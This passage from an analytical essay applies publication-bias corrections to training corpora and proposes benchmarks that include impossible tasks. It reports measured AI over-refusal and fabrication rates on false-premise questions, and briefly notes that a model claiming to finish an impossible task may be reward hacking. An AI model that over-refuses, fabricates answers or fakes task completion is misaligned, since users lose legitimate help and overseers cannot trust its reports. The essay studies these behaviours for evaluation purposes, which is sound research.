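Teaching a model that something is impossible has a different risk, which is that the claim may be false. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Much faster methods take about n log n, and David Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note on a proposed new algorithm that mathematicians had widely believed nothing could do better. That month OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

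Nobody had proved that n log n was the limit. The statement "nobody knows a faster method" was correct at the time, but "no faster method exists" was false even then. A model trained on the second statement would now reject a request that has a good answer. It would also have been a poor tool for discovering the algorithm, because it would have presented the search as pointless.

A proved limit stays true, but people often repeat it without its conditions. Sorting n items by comparing them in pairs takes at least on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. Programmers sometimes shorten this to "you can't sort faster than n log n", although sorting whole numbers digit by digit can be faster. A model that learned the short version would wrongly refuse some reasonable requests.

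Statements about products go out of date most easily. Soundslice couldn't import tablature in early 2025, but a training example based on that fact would have become false within months. If invented package names kept becoming real at the rate Churilov found, a list of nonexistent packages would be about 6% wrong after three years. The wrong entries might do disproportionate harm, because people are more likely to ask about a package once it exists.

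Theoretical results on errors in training examples are mixed. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, found that a finite number of unmarked false examples makes little difference to whether a learner can eventually produce only valid statements, at least for countable collections. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied learners that see pairs of statements and know only that one statement in each pair is true and the other false. Some of these learners can tolerate any finite number of bad pairs. But if the number of bad pairs grows without limit, however slowly, a worst-case sequence can make any two possible worlds indistinguishable. Real training data isn't a worst-case sequence, but outdated denials keep accumulating unless someone removes them.

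Developers can reduce the problem by including a date, a version and a reason in each statement that something is impossible. "Version 3 had no tablature importer in March 2025" stays true after version 4 adds one, and a model can learn from the date and version that the answer may have changed. Developers can also reward a model for checking a package registry before it gives an install command, which remains useful whatever names people register later.

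## Corrections for publication bias and whether they can repair a training corpus

Failures are also missing from the scientific literature, so statisticians have worked for decades on the problem and devised several ways to estimate what a body of research would show if researchers had published every study. If one of these methods worked on text, a developer could correct a training corpus without finding the failures that nobody wrote down.

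The methods build on meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same subject. The basic calculation is a weighted average:

estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect that study i found, and σᵢ is its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result from the true value. Suppose a large trial of a painkiller finds an improvement of 2 points with a standard error of 1, and a small trial finds 8 points with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1 and 1/4, so the combined estimate is 3.2 points. If three other small trials found no improvement and nobody published them, that estimate is too high, and a reader could not tell from the calculation.

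### The file drawer

*The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, describes an extreme version of publication bias, in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance and the other 95% sit in file drawers. Nobody can tell how many studies are in the drawers, so Rosenthal calculated how many it would take to overturn a published conclusion. Researchers now call this the fail-safe number.

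Suppose ten published studies each have a z-score of 2.2, meaning the effect is 2.2 times its standard error. One way to combine them is to add the z-scores and divide by the square root of the number of studies, which gives 22/√10, or about 7.0. The usual threshold for a one-sided test is 1.645. Including X unpublished studies with an average z-score of zero changes the combined score to 22/√(10 + X), which falls below the threshold once X reaches 169. That many hidden studies may seem unlikely, so the finding looks safe.

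The fail-safe number assumes that the hidden studies average zero, but they wouldn't if journals had already picked out the positive results. If the treatment has no effect, and journals publish every significant positive result and nothing else, the remaining studies have an average z-score of about −0.11, and only 69 of them are needed to overturn the conclusion. The fail-safe number also doesn't estimate the true effect, so it can't be used to correct a biased record.

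### Funnel plots and regression

A funnel plot shows each study's effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Precise studies cluster near the true effect and imprecise ones spread out on both sides, so a complete literature should look like a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, part of the wide end is empty.

Trim-and-fill, which Duval and Tweedie introduced in 2000, tries to restore the symmetry. It removes the most extreme studies from the fuller side until the rest are roughly symmetrical, then finds their center. It then puts the removed studies back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each. If the center is 2 and the removed studies found effects of 7, 8 and 9, the method adds studies with effects of −3, −4 and −5. The documentation for metafor, a widely used program for meta-analysis, warns against treating the result as a more valid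 estimate. It recommends using the method only to check how sensitive the conclusion is to one kind of publication bias.

A second approach uses the fact that small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance. If journals favor significant results, published effects should grow with the standard error. The precision-effect test (PET) fits the line

y = a + bσ

and takes a as the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. A variant called PEESE uses σ² instead of σ. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) gives the usual rule for combining them, known as PET-PEESE: if PET finds evidence of a real effect, analysts report the estimate from PEESE.

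The choice between PET and PEESE depends on one significance test, and it can change the reported effect a great deal. Suppose studies with standard errors of 1, 2 and 3 find average effects of 3, 5 and 7. PET fits these exactly with the line y = 1 + 2σ, so its estimate is 1. PEESE, with the usual weights of 1/σ², gives about 2.5.

In *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017), economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy accept the regression as a test for whether selection has occurred, but object to treating *a* as a corrected effect. Under selection, the true relation between effect and standard error is curved, so the estimate of *a* is generally biased. The size of this bias varies between fields. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta analysis of correlations* reports that PET-PEESE effectively removes the bias under conditions typical of correlational studies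 in psychology.

### Selection models

A selection model describes how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, proposed using a range of plausible rules to see how much the conclusion changes, and argued that this had several advantages over the fail-safe number. In the version that Andrews and Kasy use, the probability density of a published result is

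f(x | θ) = p(x) f\*(x | θ) / E[p(X\*) | θ]

- x is the published result, and θ is the true effect.
- f\*(x | θ) is the density of that result before any selection.
- p(x) is the chance that a study with result x gets published.
- E[p(X\*) | θ] is the average chance of publication over all the results that a study of an effect of size θ might produce.

One of their examples is a journal that publishes every result with a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, and 10% of the others. If the true effect is zero, 5% of studies are significant and the journal publishes 14.5% of all studies. If the true effect is 2, about 52% are significant and the journal publishes 56%.

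Suppose the journal publishes a study with a z-score of 2.2. Without selection, this result would be 11 times as likely with a true effect of 2 as with a true effect of zero. Dividing each probability by the publication rate for that true effect reduces the ratio to 2.8. Andrews and Kasy also derive a corrected estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Under this journal's rule, it reduces the 2.2 to about 1.1. It would hardly change a z-score of 4, because such a strong result would probably have been published without the journal's preference.

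This correction requires knowing p, at least up to a constant factor. Andrews and Kasy estimate p in two ways. First, they compare original studies with replications, which repeat the same experiment on new participants. Without selection, a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse, so they use any excess of the first kind to estimate how much journals favor significant results. Second, they compare published studies with different standard errors, assuming that large and small studies examine equally large effects.

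For 18 laboratory experiments in economics, the replications suggested that an insignificant result was only 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one. The second method gave 3.8%. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors about as large as the estimates or larger, but both indicate severe selection. After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with two before.

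### When the corrections fail

Researchers who propose a new correction usually test it on simulated studies they designed themselves, so they can choose conditions that favor it. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, addressed this by running many corrections on four existing sets of simulations. One set came from Carter and colleagues, whose 2019 comparison was unusual because it didn't introduce a new method.

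Almost all of the methods found nonexistent effects so often that a significant result was only weak evidence of a real one. For example, if a method reports an effect in 90% of cases where one exists and 45% where none does, a significant result only doubles the odds that the effect is real. A nonsignificant result was fairly good evidence that there was no effect. The exception was RoBMA, which averages the results of several corrections. Bartoš helped to develop it, although other researchers had designed the simulations.

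One selection model, p-uniform\*, behaved erratically in two of the four sets. Bartoš and colleagues traced this to simulated literatures with few or no nonsignificant results, which left the method little data for estimating how selection worked.

Corrections can work well when fewer results are missing. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) describes a simulation in which publication bias removed 118 of 300 studies, or about two-fifths. Using only the remaining 182, RoBMA roughly recovered the distribution of the original 300, though with more uncertainty. In the 1,000-goal example, people document half of the 600 reachable goals and 2% of the 400 unreachable ones, so the corpus is missing 98% of the failures.

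### What these methods need and a corpus lacks

Meta-analysis requires results on a common scale. The economics experiments measured many different things, but dividing each effect by its standard error made the results comparable. A how-to page reports no such number. Its nearest equivalent is a yes or no answer to whether the goal can be reached, and a funnel plot of those answers would show no useful shape.

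A page has no standard error, so PET-PEESE and trim-and-fill can't be applied to a corpus. The number of pages about a goal and the votes on a forum answer would be poor substitutes because they mostly measure popularity, which also affects whether people write about the goal at all. Trim-and-fill would also have to add the mirror image of a page of instructions, which would be an invented statement that something is impossible. A working guide to importing tablature into one program doesn't imply that another program can't import it.

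Selection models can handle yes-or-no results, but a single selection rule is unlikely to fit a whole corpus. Even within economics, Andrews and Kasy found very different patterns. In research on the minimum wage, significant negative effects on employment were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant results. In research on deworming children, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection. Selection on the web presumably varies even more. If people document 10% of the missing features in programming languages but 0.5% of those in music programs, the right weights for the two kinds of page are 10 and 200, and a common weight of 50 would be badly wrong for both.

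These models also need every kind of result to have some chance of appearing. If people mention a missing feature 2% of the time, weighting can give those mentions more influence. But if a researcher invented a package name this morning, weighting can't help because there are no denials of the package's existence to weight.

There is a less obvious problem with estimating selection from text, which is that many facts about software leave no room for chance. The replication method works because a second experiment can disagree with the first, and Andrews and Kasy prove it only for cases where any pair of possible results could occur. If a program can import tablature, it will import it again when someone checks. Repeating every documented procedure would show which pages are accurate, but it wouldn't reveal how many failures people left out. (Reports of individual attempts are noisier, because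 someone can fail at a task that works for others. The method might therefore help to estimate how readily people report a failed attempt at something possible.)

### Reweighting the 1,000 goals

If a developer knew the recording rates, they could easily correct the corpus by weighting each page by one divided by its chance of being recorded. The corpus has 300 pages of instructions, recorded at a rate of 50%, and 8 impossibility statements, recorded at a rate of 2%. Weighting them gives 300/0.5 = 600 reachable goals and 8/0.02 = 400 unreachable goals, which are the true numbers. This works because each unreachable goal has a 2% chance of producing a page that counts 50 times, so on average it counts once.

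In training, the developer would multiply each page's loss by its weight:

loss = Σ (1/πᵢ)(−log qᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the chance that page i's goal would have been recorded, and qᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the page's answer. A model that couldn't tell the goals apart would then learn to give steps 60% of the time instead of 97%. It would learn the same if the true recording rates were 25% and 1%, since only their ratio affects the proportions. So a developer could restore the balance without knowing how many goals there are.

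However, 60% is the right figure for all 1,000 goals, and users may mostly ask about the 692 that have no page. To match those goals, the weights should be (1 − π)/π, which is 1 for instructions and 49 for impossibility statements. The table shows the results for a model that learned each set of proportions, couldn't tell the goals apart, and answered questions about the undocumented ones.

| Weights for instructions and impossibility statements | Replies that give steps | False how-to answers | Over-refusals |
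|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 97% | 55% | 1% |
| 2 and 50 | 60% | 34% | 17% |
| 1 and 49 | 43% | 25% | 25% |

False how-to answers fall by more than half, but added over-refusals offset most of that reduction, so the total error rate drops only from 56% to 49%. Reweighting changes the model's default reply but adds no information about which undocumented goals are unreachable. If the model always chose its most probable reply, the weighting in the second row would not help, because giving steps would still have a 60% probability. The weighting in the third row would make it refuse everything.

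The weights could help more with a model that has partial knowledge. Suppose the model has some internal sign that a goal is impossible, but its prior probability of giving steps is so high that the sign rarely changes the answer. Lowering that prior could let the sign change the answer more often. Whether this happens depends on how well the model can distinguish possible goals from impossible ones, which the recording rates don't measure.

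Large weights also make the result depend on very few pages. The number of impossibility statements in the example would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. If people happened to write 5 instead of 8, the corrected number of unreachable goals would fall from 400 to 250, and the estimated share of reachable goals would be 71%. If they wrote 11, the corrected number would be 550 and the share 52%. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 47, which means the 308 weighted pages estimate an average about as precisely as 47 equally weighted ones.

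Training on those pages also risks memorization, because giving a page 50 times the weight has much the same effect as including 50 copies of it. A model can lower its loss on 8 heavily weighted pages by memorizing them, down to the product names and phrasing. It might learn that Soundslice has no MIDI importer without learning when to doubt that some other program has one. Millions of varied impossibility statements would reduce this problem, but the weights would still fall mostly on the impossibilities that people like to mention.

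A correct total can hide that last problem. Suppose people document 10% of 80 well-known missing features and none of the other 320. The corpus would still contain 8 impossibility statements, and a weight of 50 would still produce a total of 400. But all of that weight would go to well-known features, leaving the obscure ones unrepresented. If the well-known cases are features that programmers expect from other languages, such as the ++ operator that Python lacks, they may not show what an invented package name looks like.

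Mistakes receive the same weights as good pages. If a classifier wrongly labeled 3 of the 300 pages of instructions as impossibility statements, the corrected number of unreachable goals would rise from 400 to 550. An outdated denial would also count 50 times. Weighting to restore the missing failures would also leave doubtful successes in place. Lee cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids, in which 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison.

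### Finding out how often people record failures

How much a researcher has to assume when correcting for publication bias depends on what they know about unpublished work. Andrews and Kasy distinguish three situations: the researcher sees only published results, also knows which studies went unpublished but not what they found, or knows the unpublished results as well. A text corpus by itself leaves a researcher in the first situation. Improving on it requires a list of attempts that someone compiled before knowing how they would turn out.

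Medicine has such lists, because researchers usually enter a clinical trial in a public registry before it begins, and the entry remains even if they never publish. *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis* (2024) notes that registries vary in what they record but commonly give the planned number of participants. Huang, Morikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting*, use that number to estimate how publication depends on a trial's result. They weight each published result by one divided by its estimated probability of publication, and choose those probabilities so that the weighted trials match the full registry in number and in the sum of the square roots of their sizes. In their simulations this removed the bias, although their proof requires the assumed form of the selection rule to be correct.

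A similar calculation could work for how-to goals. Suppose a developer has a list of all 1,000 goals, 500 for free programs and 500 for paid ones, without knowing which are reachable. The corpus has 200 pages of instructions and 2 impossibility statements about the free programs, and 100 and 6 about the paid ones. If a is the weight for instructions and b is the weight for impossibility statements, then

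200a + 2b = 500 and 100a + 6b = 500

The solution is a = 2 and b = 50, which correctly gives 600 reachable goals and 400 unreachable ones without the developer having to test any. But the method assumes that people record successes at the same rate for free and paid programs, and that the same is true of failures. The result is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the counts. One more impossibility statement about the free programs would change the estimate to 500 reachable goals, and one fewer would change it to 682.

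Declined feature requests might provide a suitable list for software. Many developers keep a public record of the features users request, including those they later reject. A researcher could take 300 rejected requests and search the rest of the corpus for a statement that each feature is missing. If 12 of the features had one, the recording rate would be about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 6%. The corresponding weights range from about 16 to 56, so the correction would be uncertain even with this fairly large sample. The rate would probably also be too high for things nobody has thought to request, because users request features they want and have noticed are missing.

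Laboratory records could be better still if the laboratory logs every experiment automatically. Comparing the logs with the laboratory's publications would directly give the recording rates for successes and failures. This is the third situation that Andrews and Kasy describe. It largely removes the need for a correction, because a developer with the complete logs can train on the failures themselves.

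### Weighting, unlabeled goals and data mixing

Huang and colleagues apply inverse-probability weighting, a general technique for missing data, to trials. The technique is easiest to use when the chance of being included depends on something researchers can measure for everyone. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) gives the example of a pneumonia trial that enrolls 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. If half of all patients are severely ill, 70% of the people in the trial will be. If 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones recover on the new drug, the trial's overall recovery rate will be 52%, but giving the two groups equal weight yields the correct 60%.

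This repair works because severity explains who entered the trial. He and colleagues prove that the repair is valid when, within each group, a patient's outcome is unrelated to whether the trial included them. Missing text about impossibility breaks that condition. Even within a single program, people are more likely to write about a feature because it works. Weighting a corpus by topic, product or language could correct an excess of pages about Python but would not change the imbalance between successes and failures within those pages.

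Data mixing, in which developers choose how much of each kind of text to train on, usually has this limitation too. The formats that Wettig and colleagues mixed, such as tutorials and customer support, don't separate successes from failures. A developer could, however, create a category for impossibility statements, train small models with different weights for it, and choose the weight that most reduces false how-to answers without causing much over-refusal. This approach relies on testing the resulting models instead of knowing the recording rates, so its value depends on whether the test resembles what users ask. The weight that works best for a small model also may not suit a large one.

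Learning from positive and unlabeled data is better suited to failures that nobody recorded. Researchers use this technique when they have some confirmed examples of a category and many items that might or might not belong to it. Here the 300 goals with instructions are the confirmed examples, and the other 700 are unlabeled. If c is the share of reachable goals that have instructions, then

P(reachable) = P(has instructions) / c

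With c = 0.5, the overall chance that a goal is reachable is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The calculation doesn't use the impossibility statements, so it would give the same answer if there were none. It can also give different estimates for different kinds of goals. If only 10% of goals of a certain kind have instructions, then 20% of goals of that kind should be reachable. Among those with no page, about 11% should be reachable.

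The technique needs a list of goals that includes undocumented ones, which could come from users' questions to a chatbot. It also needs c, the share of reachable goals that are documented. If the true share were 40% instead of 50%, the estimate would rise from 600 reachable goals to 750. The usual assumption that the documented goals are a random sample of the reachable ones is clearly false for software, because writers concentrate on popular features. A developer would have to estimate c separately for popular and obscure features, probably by testing some of each. Still, this seems to me the most promising of the statistical methods for nonexistence, because it depends on how completely people document what works, which a developer can check against real products.

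### Collecting failures first

Lee argues for publishing failures and including them in training data, which would correct the bias "at its source". This has an advantage over reweighting when people have recorded only a few failures. If somebody picked 100 of the 392 undocumented unreachable goals at random, confirmed that each was unreachable and recorded this, the corpus would have 108 impossibility statements, and each would need a weight of only 3.7 instead of 50. The effective sample size would rise from 47 to 373. The corpus would also contain information that no set of weights could provide, so a user who asked about any of those 100 goals could get a correct answer.

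Anyone collecting failures has to separate them by kind. Lee proposes three categories: experiments that failed because of a poor method, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. The same categories would be useful for how-to text. If a corpus labeled both a user's failed search and a developer's denial as "this can't be done", models would learn to refuse requests for things that work.

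Nobody can collect every failure, because a model can invent any number of package names and the tools an agent lacks vary by session. Collection is most useful where the questions are limited in number and the answers matter to many people, as with the question of which common file types a popular program can import.

To correct a corpus for missing failures, a developer needs to know how often people record them. Except for the risky calculation from free and paid programs, the only way to learn this is to find failures that people didn't record, which can then also be used for training. A sensible plan would be to test a random sample of goals, add the results to the corpus, and use the same sample to set modest weights for the older pages. Selection models would help explain why the weights are needed, but most of the improvement would probably come from the new pages.

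## What meta-analysis suggests for testing models

Tests of language models can have the same gap as a training corpus. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to grade the answers. Somebody has usually solved the tasks already, because a grader needs a correct answer to compare against. Erziev (2025), in *BSBench*, points out that people expect benchmark questions to have at least one unambiguous solution. On such a test, a model that always answers is not penalized for it, because the test contains no requests that it should decline.

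### How benchmarks lose their impossible tasks

Researchers occasionally document the filtering. *CREPE* (2022), a dataset of questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, mentions an earlier dataset from the same forum, whose builders left out the 10% of questions they found to rest on a false presupposition. Some selection can affect even a test of infeasible tasks, since FeasiGen has to start with tasks that agents have completed.

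Other filters depend on how well models score. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 open base models and excluded two groups of math tasks because few models scored above zero. That was reasonable, since a test that nearly every model fails is little use for ranking them. But a test builder who applied the same rule to individual tasks would remove every impossible task, because no model can produce a working solution to one.

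Some benchmarks have the opposite problem. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, note that up to 100% of the questions in tests of false-premise detection have false premises. A model that rejected every question would do very well on tests where nearly all the premises are false.

### Choosing tasks before knowing which can be done

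In science, registered reports are a partial remedy for a version of this problem. Journals accept them based on the question and the method, before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found positive results in 44% of registered reports, compared with 96% of standard psychology papers. They suggest that the format plausibly reduces publication bias, false positives or both.

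The equivalent rule for a benchmark is to fix the sample of tasks before finding out which can be done. A builder could draw 1,000 how-to requests at random from a log of real conversations and publish the list along with the grading rules. Experts would work out which requests have a valid procedure only after that, and every request would stay in the test whatever they found. Lee's proposed test on clinical trials would have a similar advantage, because the registry lists trials that failed as well as ones that succeeded.

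Experts won't be able to settle every request. Suppose they find procedures for 880, establish that 70 are impossible and can't decide about the other 50. Dropping those 50 would bring back the selection that the rule was supposed to prevent. The builder should keep them and report the share of impossible requests as a range, here 7% to 12%.

### How common impossible requests need to be

How much the missing tasks matter depends on how often users ask for impossible things. Suppose model A solves 90% of solvable tasks and fabricates an answer to every impossible one, while model B solves 85% and correctly declines 80% of the impossible ones. An ordinary benchmark would rank A first. If a share p of requests is impossible, and a correct refusal counts as much as a correct answer, the scores are

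A = 0.90(1 − p)

B = 0.85(1 − p) + 0.80p

B does better when 0.80p is greater than 0.05(1 − p), which means when p exceeds 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%.

There is no good estimate of this share for how-to requests. The closest figures are for questions with false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues classified 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that about 13% had one. They also cite 21% for one earlier dataset and 25% for another, *CREPE*. Because the WildChat sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 13% is wide, roughly 7% to 21%, but all of it is above 5.9%.

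These figures may not carry over to how-to requests. One false presupposition in *CREPE* is that a fan's motion generates heat, which a model can correct while still giving a useful explanation. The figures also depend heavily on definitions, since two teams that studied the same Reddit forum arrived at 10% and 25%. Zhang and colleagues' finding that 7.5% of Alpaca's instructions were infeasible for a text-only model is a closer match, but those instructions didn't come from ordinary users. All of these estimates favor model B. I still expect a much lower share for an assistant that people mostly use to edit text.

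A test with a realistic share of false-premise questions can also favor less cautious methods. Wang and colleagues compared asking the model the question directly with several methods for catching false premises. The methods that caught the most false premises tended to do worst on ordinary questions, because they also rejected true premises. When false-premise questions counted for 13% of the score, asking directly scored highest.

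Fact-checking was the weak point. Without any documents to consult, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false premises about cancer but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. If 13% of premises were false, a checker with these rates would judge about 41% of all premises correctly, while one that accepted everything would be right 87% of the time. On a different dataset, Gemini with web search rejected 94% of the false premises and accepted 76% of the true ones. At the same 13% rate, it would be right about 79% of the time, which is still worse than accepting everything unless missing a false premise does more harm than rejecting a true one.

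### Reporting two error rates

The best balance between fabrication and over-refusal depends on the users, so a test should report the two rates separately. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on people's own devices, does this. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and declined 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Readers can combine these rates with their own estimate of p. Given 1,000 questions, the model would produce about 90 fabrications and 6 over-refusals if 13% had false premises, and about 14 and 7 if only 2% did.

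The over-refusal rate is only informative if the answerable questions are hard enough to tell apart from the unanswerable ones. If they are all about familiar things, a model can do well by declining anything unfamiliar. A request for the invented package dotenv-vault-lite should therefore be paired with a request for a real package that few people use. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses this kind of control, comparing unanswerable items with obscure but real ones. The model is about equally unlikely to know the answer in both cases, but the honest reply is different.

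*RefusalBench* (2025) makes changes of varying severity to questions about a passage. In one example, the passage states that a planned car called the Model Z was never released, and the question asks how many were sold. The model should point out the false premise. Some of the mildest changes leave the question answerable, so a model can't do well by refusing whenever something seems odd.

With matched pairs, a builder can also give credit only when a model gets both tasks in a pair right. A model that always answers and one that always declines could each get half of the individual items right, but both would score zero on pairs. Model B would score about 68% if its successes on the two kinds of task were independent (0.85 × 0.80). This score measures how well a model tells possible tasks from impossible ones. Because it doesn't depend on how common impossible requests are, it can't show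 which model would serve a given group of users best.

### Building impossible tasks

Erziev wrote 40 impossible tasks for BSBench. Thirty break the rules of logic or mathematics, such as drawing a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8. Eight would break the laws of nature, and two are beyond current technology. A model's score is the share of its replies that don't clearly say the task is impossible. All the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, failed often. Erziev also suggests using such tasks to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the work, since a model that claims to have completed an impossible task has either made a mistake or cheated.

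BSBench has no solvable counterparts to its impossible questions, so a model that called everything impossible would get a perfect score. Erziev proposes altering existing tests, which would fix this because the original question can serve as the control. If the answer to a math problem is x = 7, a test builder can add the condition that x must be greater than 100. In a multiple-choice test, the builder can replace the correct option with a wrong one.

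Erziev tried the second method on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When "There is no correct answer" replaced the correct option, the average score fell by around 50%. In another version, which used a meaningless phrase instead, Claude 3.7 sometimes wrote that the question might contain an error but still picked the closest option. The scoring counted only the chosen letter, so some of these failures may have occurred because the format left no room for an objection. A model may also have memorized the original answer, so Erziev considers newly written questions safer.

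Adding a contradiction produces only structural impossibility. Testing for nonexistence would require pairs of real and invented features, with regular checks that nobody had built the invented ones.

### Charging for wrong answers

Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, the prompt states the penalty for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

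c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the formula becomes 4c − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that would make answering worthwhile above 67%. The later version uses 3.)

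For how-to requests, scoring should also treat "That can't be done" as a claim about the world, which earns one point if true and loses three if false. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a goal is reachable, and its steps would work in half of those cases. The steps then have a 30% chance of working, and a denial has a 40% chance of being true. Both are below the 75% needed to break even, so the best reply is "I don't know".

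This distinction affects the comparison between A and B. Suppose both models give wrong steps for 10% of the solvable tasks, and B also fails to solve another 5% that A solves. If B answers "I don't know" on those extra tasks, it scores higher than A once 1.5% of requests are impossible. If B falsely answers that the tasks can't be done, those answers are penalized too, and the break-even share is again 5.9%.

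### Whether models follow the stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The new scoring changed which methods looked worthwhile. In one method, the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary grading, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 with a stated penalty of 1 point. A penalty would also reverse the ranking of two smaller models. Without a stated rule, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. If each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions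 and GPT-5-mini about −5.

Smaller open models seem to respond much more to the wording than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. In some conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
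|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Models abstained far more often with the extra line, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect with the line and slightly lowered abstention without it. For up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, the pattern of answering and abstaining was inconsistent with fixed beliefs. For example, a model might decline at one threshold and answer at a higher one.

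A high abstention rate at a single threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the rule, since the model may not be responding to the rule at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when no threshold was stated, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. In a test that used only t = 0.75, this default behavior could easily be mistaken for following the rule. Builders should test several thresholds and check that abstention rises with them.

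### Correcting and stress-testing the results

Some corrections for publication bias require standard errors, so they can be applied to benchmark scores but not to how-to pages. Liu and colleagues used one such correction, PET-PEESE, to check whether selective reporting had exaggerated the benefits of certain choices in a model's network design. They estimated each choice's effect on about six benchmarks, adjusting for model size and the amount of training text. The corrected effects were small, and the largest listed, 0.034, had wide uncertainty. The correction didn't change the researchers' overall conclusions.

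Six effects are very few for this kind of regression, and they aren't independent, because the same models took all the tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't correct for designs that nobody trained or reported. The method also can't replace the math tasks they excluded or show how models would handle impossible requests that no benchmark contains.

For missing tasks, a sensitivity analysis is more useful: recalculating the result under different assumptions about what is missing. The fail-safe number is a crude version of this. If model A beats model B by 900 to 850 on a benchmark of 1,000 solvable tasks, and each impossible task would add an average of 0.8 points to B's score and nothing to A's, then adding 63 impossible tasks would put B ahead.

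Like the original, this number depends on a guess about how the missing cases would have turned out, and it doesn't indicate how many are missing. If B declined only 40% of the impossible tasks, it would take 126 of them for B to overtake A. A table showing the number under several assumptions is more informative.

| Share of requests that are impossible | Model A | Model B, declining 80% of them | Model B, declining 40% of them |
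|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 2% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| 6% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| 13% | 78.3% | 84.4% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 73.8% |

Under either assumption, A is better if p is below 5.9% and B is better if p is above about 11%. Between those values, the choice depends on how often B declines impossible requests, so someone choosing a model for users in that range should measure that rate before refining the estimate of p.

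### From better tests to better models

Researchers could use the requests from paired tests to compare base models with their post-trained versions. Testing only finished models can't show whether false answers come from a gap in the corpus or a fault in the rewards. Erziev asks whether models answer impossible questions because most training questions have answers, but BSBench can't settle that without information about how developers trained each model.

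Developers may also find it hard to train models to follow the new scoring. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at an untrained threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% compared with 31%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the first version's answer rate at a threshold of 0.75 from about 1% to more than 90%, and also made the second version answer nearly everything.

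Even a model that followed the threshold perfectly would have to look up whether an obscure feature exists, because a penalty for wrong answers can only encourage it to answer "I don't know."
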